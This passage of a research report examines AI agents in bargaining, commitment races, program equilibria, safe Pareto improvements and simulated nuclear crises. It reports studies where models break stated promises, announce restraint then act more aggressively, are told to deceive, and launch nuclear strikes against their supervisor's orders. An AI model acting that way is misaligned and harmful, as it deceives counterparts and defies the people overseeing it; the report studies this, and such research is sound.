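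People may also be more willing to accept a poor deal from an agent that represents someone. In a third group in Osaka, the AI's earnings could go to another participant, and acceptance of offers below 50 points rose from 86% to 98%. The size of the increase is uncertain because each group had only 26 people, who made several decisions each. Commercial agents normally represent someone. Fu and colleagues mention, for example, that Walmart already uses chatbots to negotiate with suppliers. The higher rate may therefore be the better guide to how people will treat these agents.

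People might protect themselves by checking what an agent tells them, but their instincts are a poor guide to whether it is lying. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). If an agent claims to have a rival offer, asking for a written copy would work better than judging whether the agent sounds honest.

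People also change how they play when they know they are facing an AI. Teo cites Barak and Costa-Gomes's finding that people choose lower numbers in the guessing game against language models than against other people, so their choices are closer to equilibrium. A forecast based on how people bargain with each other could therefore misjudge how they will bargain with AI.

Current models may do better than these results suggest, because the experiments used older ones. Qian and colleagues tested models from 2024, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 in their sessions with people, and the newest model in these bargaining experiments is GPT-5.4, which Fu and colleagues tested in March 2026. However, GPT-6 Astra did only slightly better than GPT-5.4 in Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games, so the newer models' lead over people may not be much larger. A useful trial would repeat the property negotiation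 with each new model, have people and AI each play both roles, and include pairs of people for comparison.

The evidence makes it likely that agents will regularly get better terms than unaided people in text negotiations over price, but it doesn't yet support a forecast that agents will be able to persuade almost anyone to accept almost anything. The people in these trials also had to negotiate alone. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people negotiated in pairs and some improved their results by consulting an AI agent. People could also send their own agent to negotiate, and the outcome would then depend on the difference in ability between the two agents.

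## Commitments and threats among more capable agents

A weaker agent can gain an advantage over a stronger one if it can commit irreversibly to a demand. Once the stronger agent sees that the demand won't change, its best response is to accept, and the better it is at finding best responses, the more reliably it will accept.

### Why binding oneself can pay

An agent makes a commitment when it binds its own future action in a way that others can observe and believe. As *Conditional Recall* (2025) recounts, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. In the earlier bicycle sale, the seller would accept anything above $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100. Suppose the buyer leaves her cards at home and brings only $62. A seller who knows this is better off taking her $62 than selling to the dealer for $60, so the buyer gets 95% of the surplus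 without any skill at haggling. If the seller doesn't believe her and holds out for $80, she can't buy the bicycle.

Two AI agents splitting 10 units can face the same situation. Before they talk, each can commit to demanding 8 or stay flexible. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
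| First agent committed | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two flexible agents split evenly. If one agent is committed to getting 8, a flexible agent accepts 2, because the alternative is 0. Two committed agents can't both get 8, so they both get nothing.

There is one equilibrium in which only the first agent commits and another in which only the second does, and each agent prefers the one that gives it 8. If nothing tells them which to play, two identical agents may end up in a third equilibrium, where both commit at random with the same probability. Let p be the chance that the other agent commits. Then

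payoff from committing = 8(1 − p)

payoff from staying flexible = 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p

An agent will randomise only if committing and not committing have the same expected payoff. If the other agent commits with probability p, this requires 8 − 8p = 5 − 3p, so p = 0.6. Both agents commit, and the talks fail, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Each agent's expected payoff is 3.2, compared with the 5 it would get if neither could commit.

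Greedier commitments do more damage. If the committed demand is d instead of 8, the same calculation gives p = (d − 5)/5.

| Committed demand | Chance that each agent commits | Talks that fail | Each agent expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

The calculation assumes that both agents already play the equilibrium perfectly, so poor reasoning doesn't cause these failures and greater competence wouldn't reduce the 36%.

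### How a rigid agent profits from a clever one

The committed agent could be a one-line program that always demands 8. If q is the chance that its opponent notices the commitment, believes it and gives in, the program earns 8q on average, which beats an even split when q is above 62.5%. It earns an average of 4 against opponents that give in half the time and 7.6 against opponents that give in 95% of the time.

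Language models already have some of the ability that would lead them to yield. In Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games, models won more when they knew what strategy a fixed program was using. An agent that adapts so well to a fixed opponent should also see that yielding for a payoff of 2 is better than getting 0.

GPT-5.4 was less accommodating in Fu and colleagues' bargaining experiment, where it rejected offers it would have done better to accept. Making a rigid demand of such an agent would be riskier. A later model that corrected the mistake would do better in any single negotiation, but other agents would have more reason to commit to such demands when facing it.

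### The race to commit first

If the first agent to commit gets 8, both agents want to be first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this pressure could lead AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully. The argument is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Kokotajlo describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten when they expect the other side to give in, and give in to credible threats unless they expect this to invite many more. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver can beat such an opponent by being the first to throw out the steering wheel.

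Committing first helps an agent only if its opponent learns of the commitment while still able to change its own plans. An agent that commits on Monday gains nothing if its opponent commits on Tuesday without having heard about it. An agent that keeps thinking therefore risks learning that the other side has already committed, even though both would benefit if both thought longer.

Agents that commit early may also commit to incompatible ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. Suppose A and B have to share ten hours of computing time, and A can use all ten hours while B can use only five. The Nash bargaining solution gives each five hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 6.7 hours for A and 3.3 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution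 and B to the Nash solution, A demands 6.7 hours and B demands five. Their demands total 11.7 hours, and each considers the other's demand bullying.

People rarely end up in such fights, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why AI systems might. An AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, which others might find easier to believe than a person's word. Some systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or have less reason to worry about their reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and does not estimate how much an agent would lose by waiting, which would determine how strong the pressure to commit early is.

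Even a short delay in communication could cause a clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

### Why early commitments may fail

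An early commitment is useless if the other side doesn't see or believe it. *Conditional Recall* points out that legal contracts don't cover every case and cost money to enforce, and that reputation works only if others monitor behaviour accurately and the players care enough about the future. A chatbot that types "I can't go below $80" hasn't committed to anything, because it can still accept $70 in its next message. It would be committed if its payment software blocked any sale below $80, the buyer could check this, and nobody could secretly change the setting.

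An agent can also refuse to reward commitments. In the split-10 game, suppose it accepts an offer of 2 only 60% of the time. An opponent who commits to keeping 8 then earns 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, less than the 5 from an even split. If an opponent commits anyway, the agent gets 1.2 on average instead of 2. The policy deters opponents only if they learn of it before they commit, so it is itself a commitment that has to be made early.

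Another defence is to avoid learning what the other side has committed to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an AI could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster. In the split-10 game, an agent that refuses to look can't be pushed into accepting 2, but if both agents refuse, they can still commit to incompatible demands.

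Commitments can also depend on what the other side does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, which bind each party only if the other is bound too, and shops that promise to match a competitor's price. If both shops in a town make this promise, neither can win customers by cutting its price, so both can charge what a monopolist would. The shops benefit at their customers' expense, and AI agents that make conditional commitments to each other could similarly benefit at the expense of outsiders.

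### Programs that read each other

Software agents could make such conditional commitments by reading each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a setting in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the first section, two copies get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. The two copies are therefore a program equilibrium, in which no player can gain by replacing only their own program.

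Tennenholtz proved that this method can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. In the split-10 game that minimum is 2, because the opponent can always commit to 8. Programs can therefore enforce an even split, but also a split of 8 for one agent and 2 for the other. They remove the risk of deadlock only if the agents have already settled on the same outcome.

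The proof assumes that everyone can read the submitted programs, that these programs control the players' moves, and that they always finish running. The identical-copy rule is also fragile, since one extra space in a program would turn cooperation into defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study a more robust approach in which programs run each other instead of comparing text, so two programs that behave the same way get the same treatment.

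One program of this kind cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how the other program plays against it and does the same. The random cooperation keeps two copies from simulating each other forever. With ε at 5%, they go through about 20 levels of simulation on average before one level cooperates at random, and every level above it then cooperates. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1 on average against this one, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

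Readable code can also help aggressive agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency could make a threat more credible and so more attractive to make. For example, the one-line program that always demands 8 is extremely easy to verify.

### Sharing secrets conditionally

Agents can fail to reach a deal because one of them has information that it can't safely reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. If the first country thinks that army is probably weak, it offers too little, and the second goes to war if its army is in fact strong. The second country could prevent this by letting inspectors in, but they would also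 discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals a player's private information only to players who use a matching device. Each device commits its owner to a particular outcome once everyone has revealed their information. The second country can then open its bases knowing that the first has committed not to attack the weak point. If anyone uses a different device, the others withhold their information from that player and punish them. With these devices, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if each player expects to do at least as well as they could under this punishment.

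The paper also gives a version that doesn't require identical programs. If u is the largest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most u((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1) by deviating from it, which is about 2% of u when ε is 1%. But two copies stop calling each other only when an event of probability ε happens at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average. The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of levels, so a practical version would have to avoid repeating calculations.

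These results assume that players cannot fake the information they disclose. Players must also be able to show that the code they share governs their behaviour, without also exposing their secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they could inspect each other fully but report only their decisions. They say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and commitment ability that their framework requires.

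### Making failure less costly

Another approach is to make bargaining failures less harmful without changing how the agents bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the agents would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that want the same desert and leave the decision to representatives. If both send armies to demand it, they fight and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

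Both countries could instead tell their representatives to send only an unarmed leader, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were still worth −3. The representatives face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. But when both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each side makes the demand a quarter of the time, so they clash in one of 16 disputes on average. Removing the war raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

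Neither country has to predict how the representatives will play. The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one, since otherwise a country that kept its army could take the desert.

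The representatives must also keep bargaining as they would without a fallback. Suppose the agents in the split-10 game adopt a fallback that gives each of them 2 when both commit. If they still commit 60% of the time, each expects 3.2 + 0.36 × 2 ≈ 3.9. But if they take the fallback into account when deciding whether to commit, staying flexible no longer has an advantage, because an agent facing a committed opponent gets 2 either way. Both may then always commit and get 2 each, which is less than the 3.2 they would expect without the fallback.

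| Arrangement | Payoff when both commit | Chance that each commits | Each agent expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fallback | 0 | 60% | 3.2 |
| Fallback, bargaining unchanged | 2 | 60% | 3.9 |
| Fallback, agents bargain harder | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Risk sold to an investor | 0, plus 1.8 paid in advance | 60% | 5.0 |

The last row applies an idea from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The agents agree to collect the full 10 whatever happens, and then make their demands as before to decide who gets it. If both commit, they hand all 10 to an outside investor. The investor expects 3.6 on average, so competing investors would pay about that much in advance, or 1.8 per agent. A clash is still as bad for the agents as it was before, so they have no reason to bargain harder. The scheme works only if the agents make no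 other commitments before the sale, the investor can't influence their play, and the agents don't use the sale price to guess each other's strategy.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for safe improvements in 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing the players to pay each other made such improvements considerably more common and more valuable. It also tended to make agreeing on an improvement harder, because payments let players shift the gains between them. Some other schemes need less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can tell have been broken by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain moves.

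Agents that do form expectations about each other can still clash, even when they can read each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for users who prefer different times. If each assistant expects the other to give way, both may submit the program "always my slot", and no meeting takes place. The paper proposes adding a renegotiation step, in which each program works out the default outcome and, if it is bad for both, switches to a better outcome that both programs name, such as a third time slot.

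DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will want to include a renegotiation step. It guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is 2 in the split-10 game. The main assumption is that others won't bargain harder against an agent because it is willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists whether this holds among the open questions, along with what happens if one side commits first or if agents can't verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. An AI that commits too hastily could also lock itself out of a safe improvement it would have wanted later.

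### Language models as readers of code

For any of these proposals to work between language models, the models have to understand each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The table gives the models' accuracy after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini reason by default, so they have only one score.

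| Model | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | – | 84.2% |

Larger models did better within both the Qwen and GPT-4.1 families, and reasoning helped every model that was scored both with and without it. This is the clearest sign that an ability needed for commitment improves with scale. But the test doesn't check whether a model can recognise a conditional commitment. Tit-for-tat punishes defection, while a program that always cooperates can be exploited forever. Against a cooperative opponent, both cooperate for ten rounds, so they have the same correct answer, and a model that couldn't tell them apart could still get full marks.

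Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents were told to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents, and the agents told not to deceive lost only a moderate amount to the others.

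The programs inspected their opponents' code much more in the first stage than afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit-for-tat, which respond to an opponent's moves without reading its code. All the agents used the same base model, Kimi K2, so the experiment can't show whether more capable agents would make more use of each other's code or find better ways to deceive.

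### Language models' promises and threats

Most experiments with language models involve promises that nothing enforces. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often agents broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of play among copies of the same model. The table shows average rates for four of the games.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a restaurant bill equally | 97% | 27% | 98% |
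| Deciding whether to visit a bar that may be crowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Using a shared resource | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering for a task that benefits everyone | 29% | 62% | 66% |

No model was the most reliable in every game. Llama broke almost every promise in the first two games but only a tenth in the third. The rate of broken promises also changed with experience. In a public goods game, GPT's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. A falling rate could mean that the agents began to keep their promises, or that they began to promise only what they already planned to do.

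*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest. Its researchers assigned the promises so that every model had the same opportunities to break one. This makes the models easier to compare, but a model may be more likely to break a promise it didn't choose to make. The games also had only one round and no penalty for breaking a promise, so a selfish player had no reason to keep one that cost it money.

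People contribute more to a shared pot when they can punish each other, but some AI models contribute less. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of the amount players could contribute. A threat that works on people may therefore fail or backfire against some AI agents.

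*GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts that would test whether a model distinguishes a promise from a commitment. In some, the other party only states what it intends to do, while in others it has signed a legally binding contract with damages for breach. A model that understands the difference should rely much more on the contract. Comparing how much more each model generation relies on it would show whether models are getting better at recognising credible commitments.

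Designing good commitments is probably harder than recognising them. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

### What greater competence would change

More capable agents should find it easier to read code, write conditional commitments and notice when an opponent can't back down. They should also be harder to bluff, since a competent opponent will ask what stops a negotiator from accepting less. Empty threats should therefore become less effective and real commitments more effective. Agents would benefit less from sounding stubborn and more from being able to prove that they can't back down. Their developers would have to give them a way to prove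 this, which depends on infrastructure such as contracts and verifiable software as much as on the model.

Clashes caused by misunderstanding should become rarer, because an agent that reads a commitment correctly won't ask for 5 from an opponent bound to demand 8. Clashes between agents that commit without seeing each other's choice won't necessarily become rarer, and could become more common if agents get better at making binding commitments. Agents that reason well may still disagree about what is fair, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions are both logically consistent.

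It is hard to predict whether greater competence would speed up or slow down commitment races. A more capable agent can recognize both the danger of committing early and the advantage of committing first. Its developers' choices may matter more than its reasoning, for example if they require human approval for any irreversible commitment.

None of these experiments measured how often successive generations of models commit first, yield to a commitment or refuse to reward one. Researchers could measure this with the split-10 game by having each new model face a program that verifiably demands 8 and recording how often the model accepts 2. If acceptance rose from 50% to 90% over a few generations, the program's average earnings would rise from 4 to 7.2. In a second version, two copies of the model could commit before seeing each other's choice, and the rate of deadlock would show whether the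 model's own commitments were becoming more dangerous. A third version, with readable code, would show whether the model could use conditional commitments to avoid deadlock.

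## Conflict and crisis decisions

More competent agents should get into fewer fights caused by misjudging who would win, but better reasoning does much less to prevent fights that start because neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. Language models often escalate when researchers put them in charge of fictional countries in a crisis, though the rules and prompts of these games explain much of the escalation.

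### Why two sides would ever fight

War destroys lives and resources, so two sides should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it otherwise. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. On average, A gets p − cA from fighting and B gets 1 − p − cB. If x is A's share in a settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to war when

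p − cA < x < p + cB

If p is 0.6 and war has a cost of 0.1 for each side, both sides do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than with war. The same arithmetic applies to lawsuits. If a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000, both do better by settling for any amount between $50,000 and $70,000. Companies are much more likely to ask an AI agent to handle a dispute like this than a war.

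The range of deals that both sides would accept disappears if they disagree enough about the odds. Suppose fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the value at stake, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, and B puts A's chance at 0.5. A will accept no less than 0.7, and B will concede no more than 0.6. In general, a deal is possible only if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined cost of fighting, and here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. In 1904, Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance in a war with Russia, while Russia's leaders were almost certain of winning and refused to make real concessions.

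Lower losses from fighting also shrink the range of splits both sides would accept. If AI cut each side's losses to 0.02, only splits between 0.58 and 0.62 would remain, and a disagreement of five percentage points about the odds of winning would rule out a deal.

Fearon identifies three reasons fully rational sides might still fight. They may have private information they have reason to misrepresent, they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

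### Misjudged odds and hidden information

Two military analysts can study the same facts and reach different conclusions because wars are hard to predict. Fearon leaves this out of his three causes of war, since perfectly rational analysts with the same information would agree. But he suspects that the difficulty of prediction may explain disagreements about relative strength better than secret information does. If secret information were the main cause, leaders who faced an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should have concluded that their own chances were worse than they had thought. Fearon knows of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

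This is the best reason to expect more competent agents to fight less, but both sides have to improve. If B correctly puts A's chance of winning at 0.5 and A still believes it is 0.8, B can't offer enough to satisfy A.

Private information can cause wars even between perfect reasoners. Suppose both sides agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and that the harm to A from war would be 0.1. The harm to B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, and only B knows the amount. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

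| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 0.613 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.600 |
| 0.80 | 100% | 0.500 |

A does best by demanding 0.65 and accepting a 25% chance of war. B could avoid the risk by telling A how much war would really harm B, but B has a reason to claim that war would barely harm it, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that in this kind of model, such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A side can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops or taking some other costly step, but those steps can themselves cause the war.

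A modest improvement in reading the opponent could greatly reduce the risk of war. If A could tell only whether B's cost was above or below 0.1, it would demand 0.7 from a high-cost B and 0.6 from a low-cost B. B would accept either demand, and the risk of war would fall from 25% to zero. But a high-cost B would then get less than before, so it would have a stronger reason to hide its cost. Whether competence reduces this kind of conflict therefore depends on whether agents improve faster at reading opponents or at misleading them.

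### Deals that neither side can trust

Some wars would happen even if both sides knew everything. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value of the disputed good by fighting. A will attack unless its share is above 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is below 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Both would prefer some agreements to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, but at least one side would gain by breaking any of them. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely this large and more often raise the risk of war by leaving less room for a deal.

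A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year, and each side values next year's yield at 90% of this year's, so permanent control is worth 10. War costs each side 1. A's chance of winning is 0.4 this year but will be 0.7 from next year on.

If B attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, A can offer it at most this year's whole yield, which is 1. From next year A will be strong enough to demand 0.8 a year, leaving B with 0.2 a year, worth 1.8 today. Waiting is worth at most 2.8, so B attacks. A would promise to demand less in future, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

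Rapid AI progress could cause such a shift if one country expected its systems to give it a large military lead. Better forecasting would increase the risk of an attack, because the declining side would see the shift coming sooner and more clearly. Some of the commitment devices in the previous section could help if they worked between states. Fearon also notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength.

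Fearon finds the third cause, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. Two sides can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser, and Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. More capable agents should be good at finding such arrangements, since they already find more valuable deals in negotiations over several terms. But the people they represent may still refuse. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain, and alternating between two kings would have been politically impossible.

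### Models in simulated crises

Early experiments suggested that language models were dangerous in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as the leaders of invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, although peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones and nuclear strikes were rare.

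*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In that study, better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) looked more closely at how models reason about an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender (−95 points) to an all-out nuclear attack on cities (1,000), with a limited nuclear strike at 450. The models saw descriptions of the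 actions but not the points.

| Model | Actions close to the announcement | Average forecasting error | Forecasts within 50 points | Games in which it reached 450 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 85 points | 66% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 97 points | 59% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 149 points | 51% | 79% |

When little was at stake, 84% of Claude's actions matched its announcements. When the stakes were higher, 60 to 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Opponents could see its recent record every turn but didn't adjust. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. A gap between announcement and action doesn't prove that a model planned to deceive, although some of the models' private reasoning describes such plans.

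The forecasts are less impressive than they look, because most non-nuclear military actions are only ten points apart, so a forecast could be several steps off and still fall within 50 points. Some of the worst errors came at decisive moments. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's history of empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it forecast only another threat, and the game ended that turn in all-out nuclear war.

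At least one side reached 450 or more in 95% of games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. Threats seldom worked. The opponent's next move was less aggressive after only 27% of the 285 conditional threats. Claude was the best at forecasting its opponent but also reached 450 most often, so forecasting skill didn't go with restraint, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

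A game could count towards the 95% figure without anyone using a nuclear weapon, because two of the actions above 450 are threats to destroy cities. The figure is also a share of games rather than decisions. Outside the final turns, models reached 450 or more 28 times, out of about 650 choices in the whole tournament. Even if both sides had also done so in the final turn of every game, the total would be about 11% of choices.

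All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the game's random accidents raised it to 1,000, the level for all-out nuclear war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's chart counts these accidents as the model's behaviour. Payne's text explains the accidents, but someone who saw only the chart would wrongly think that GPT-5.2 had chosen all-out war.

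### Games that reward escalation

In Payne's game, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent held firm lost territory. The two sides also could not end the crisis by signing a settlement. Refusing to concede may simply have been good play under these rules, and the game can't show whether the models would have found a settlement that both preferred to war.

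The scenarios also included the problems that better reasoning can't remove. In one, the winner took an entire mining concession, so the stakes were indivisible. Others set a rising power against a declining one. In a fourth, the prompt for both leaders included the sentence "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". A model that attacks after reading this may be following the prompt and might not attack in other circumstances.

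GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. Chance alone would produce a split that extreme less than 1% of the time. But several of the deadline scenarios also threatened the country or its government with destruction, so the deadline may not have been the cause, as Payne acknowledges. GPT-5.2's win rate is much less certain. It won six of its eight deadline games, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 97%.

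League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from a similar game. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war when the models set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models launched nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objective rather than the model's disposition.

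*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Models learn from writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve in much more depth than how to back down or accept defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a deterrent works only if others believe in it.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say these runs can't settle the matter. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. Running the same crisis with and without an assigned objective, and with and without a list, would separate the effects of these two differences. If the models escalated only when assigned an objective, the training texts would be a poor explanation for the escalation.

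### Comparisons with people and with other tests

A language model's high rate of escalation is more significant if people playing the same game escalate less. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a two-move war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions but differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or just list the team's actions. The models also failed to reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences.

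This comparison is more informative than a simulation with no human players, such as Payne's, which can't show whether people would have behaved differently under the same rules. But the comparison used older models and had no nuclear options, and the experts were also only playing a game.

A larger test suggests that models seldom choose to use nuclear weapons when they face a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

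Even a 1.9% chance of nuclear use per decision would be alarming over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried that chance independently, about 45% of games would include nuclear use. Much of the difference between the two studies' headline figures could therefore arise because one is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers.

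Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers depended on details of the prompt. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three models. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. A forecast based on one run of each scenario would therefore be very noisy.

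None of these studies ran successive generations of models through the same crisis, so they provide no trend to project. Rivera and colleagues tested older models than Payne did, but the scenarios, scoring and instructions also differed. Researchers also cannot check these simulations against real cases. As Panda and Reddie point out, no war between nuclear-armed states has escalated to nuclear use, and AI systems have no public record of making such decisions. Lawsuits would be a better place to start, because courts and law firms have records of how people settled real disputes, although many settlements are confidential.

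### Advising a leader and acting for one

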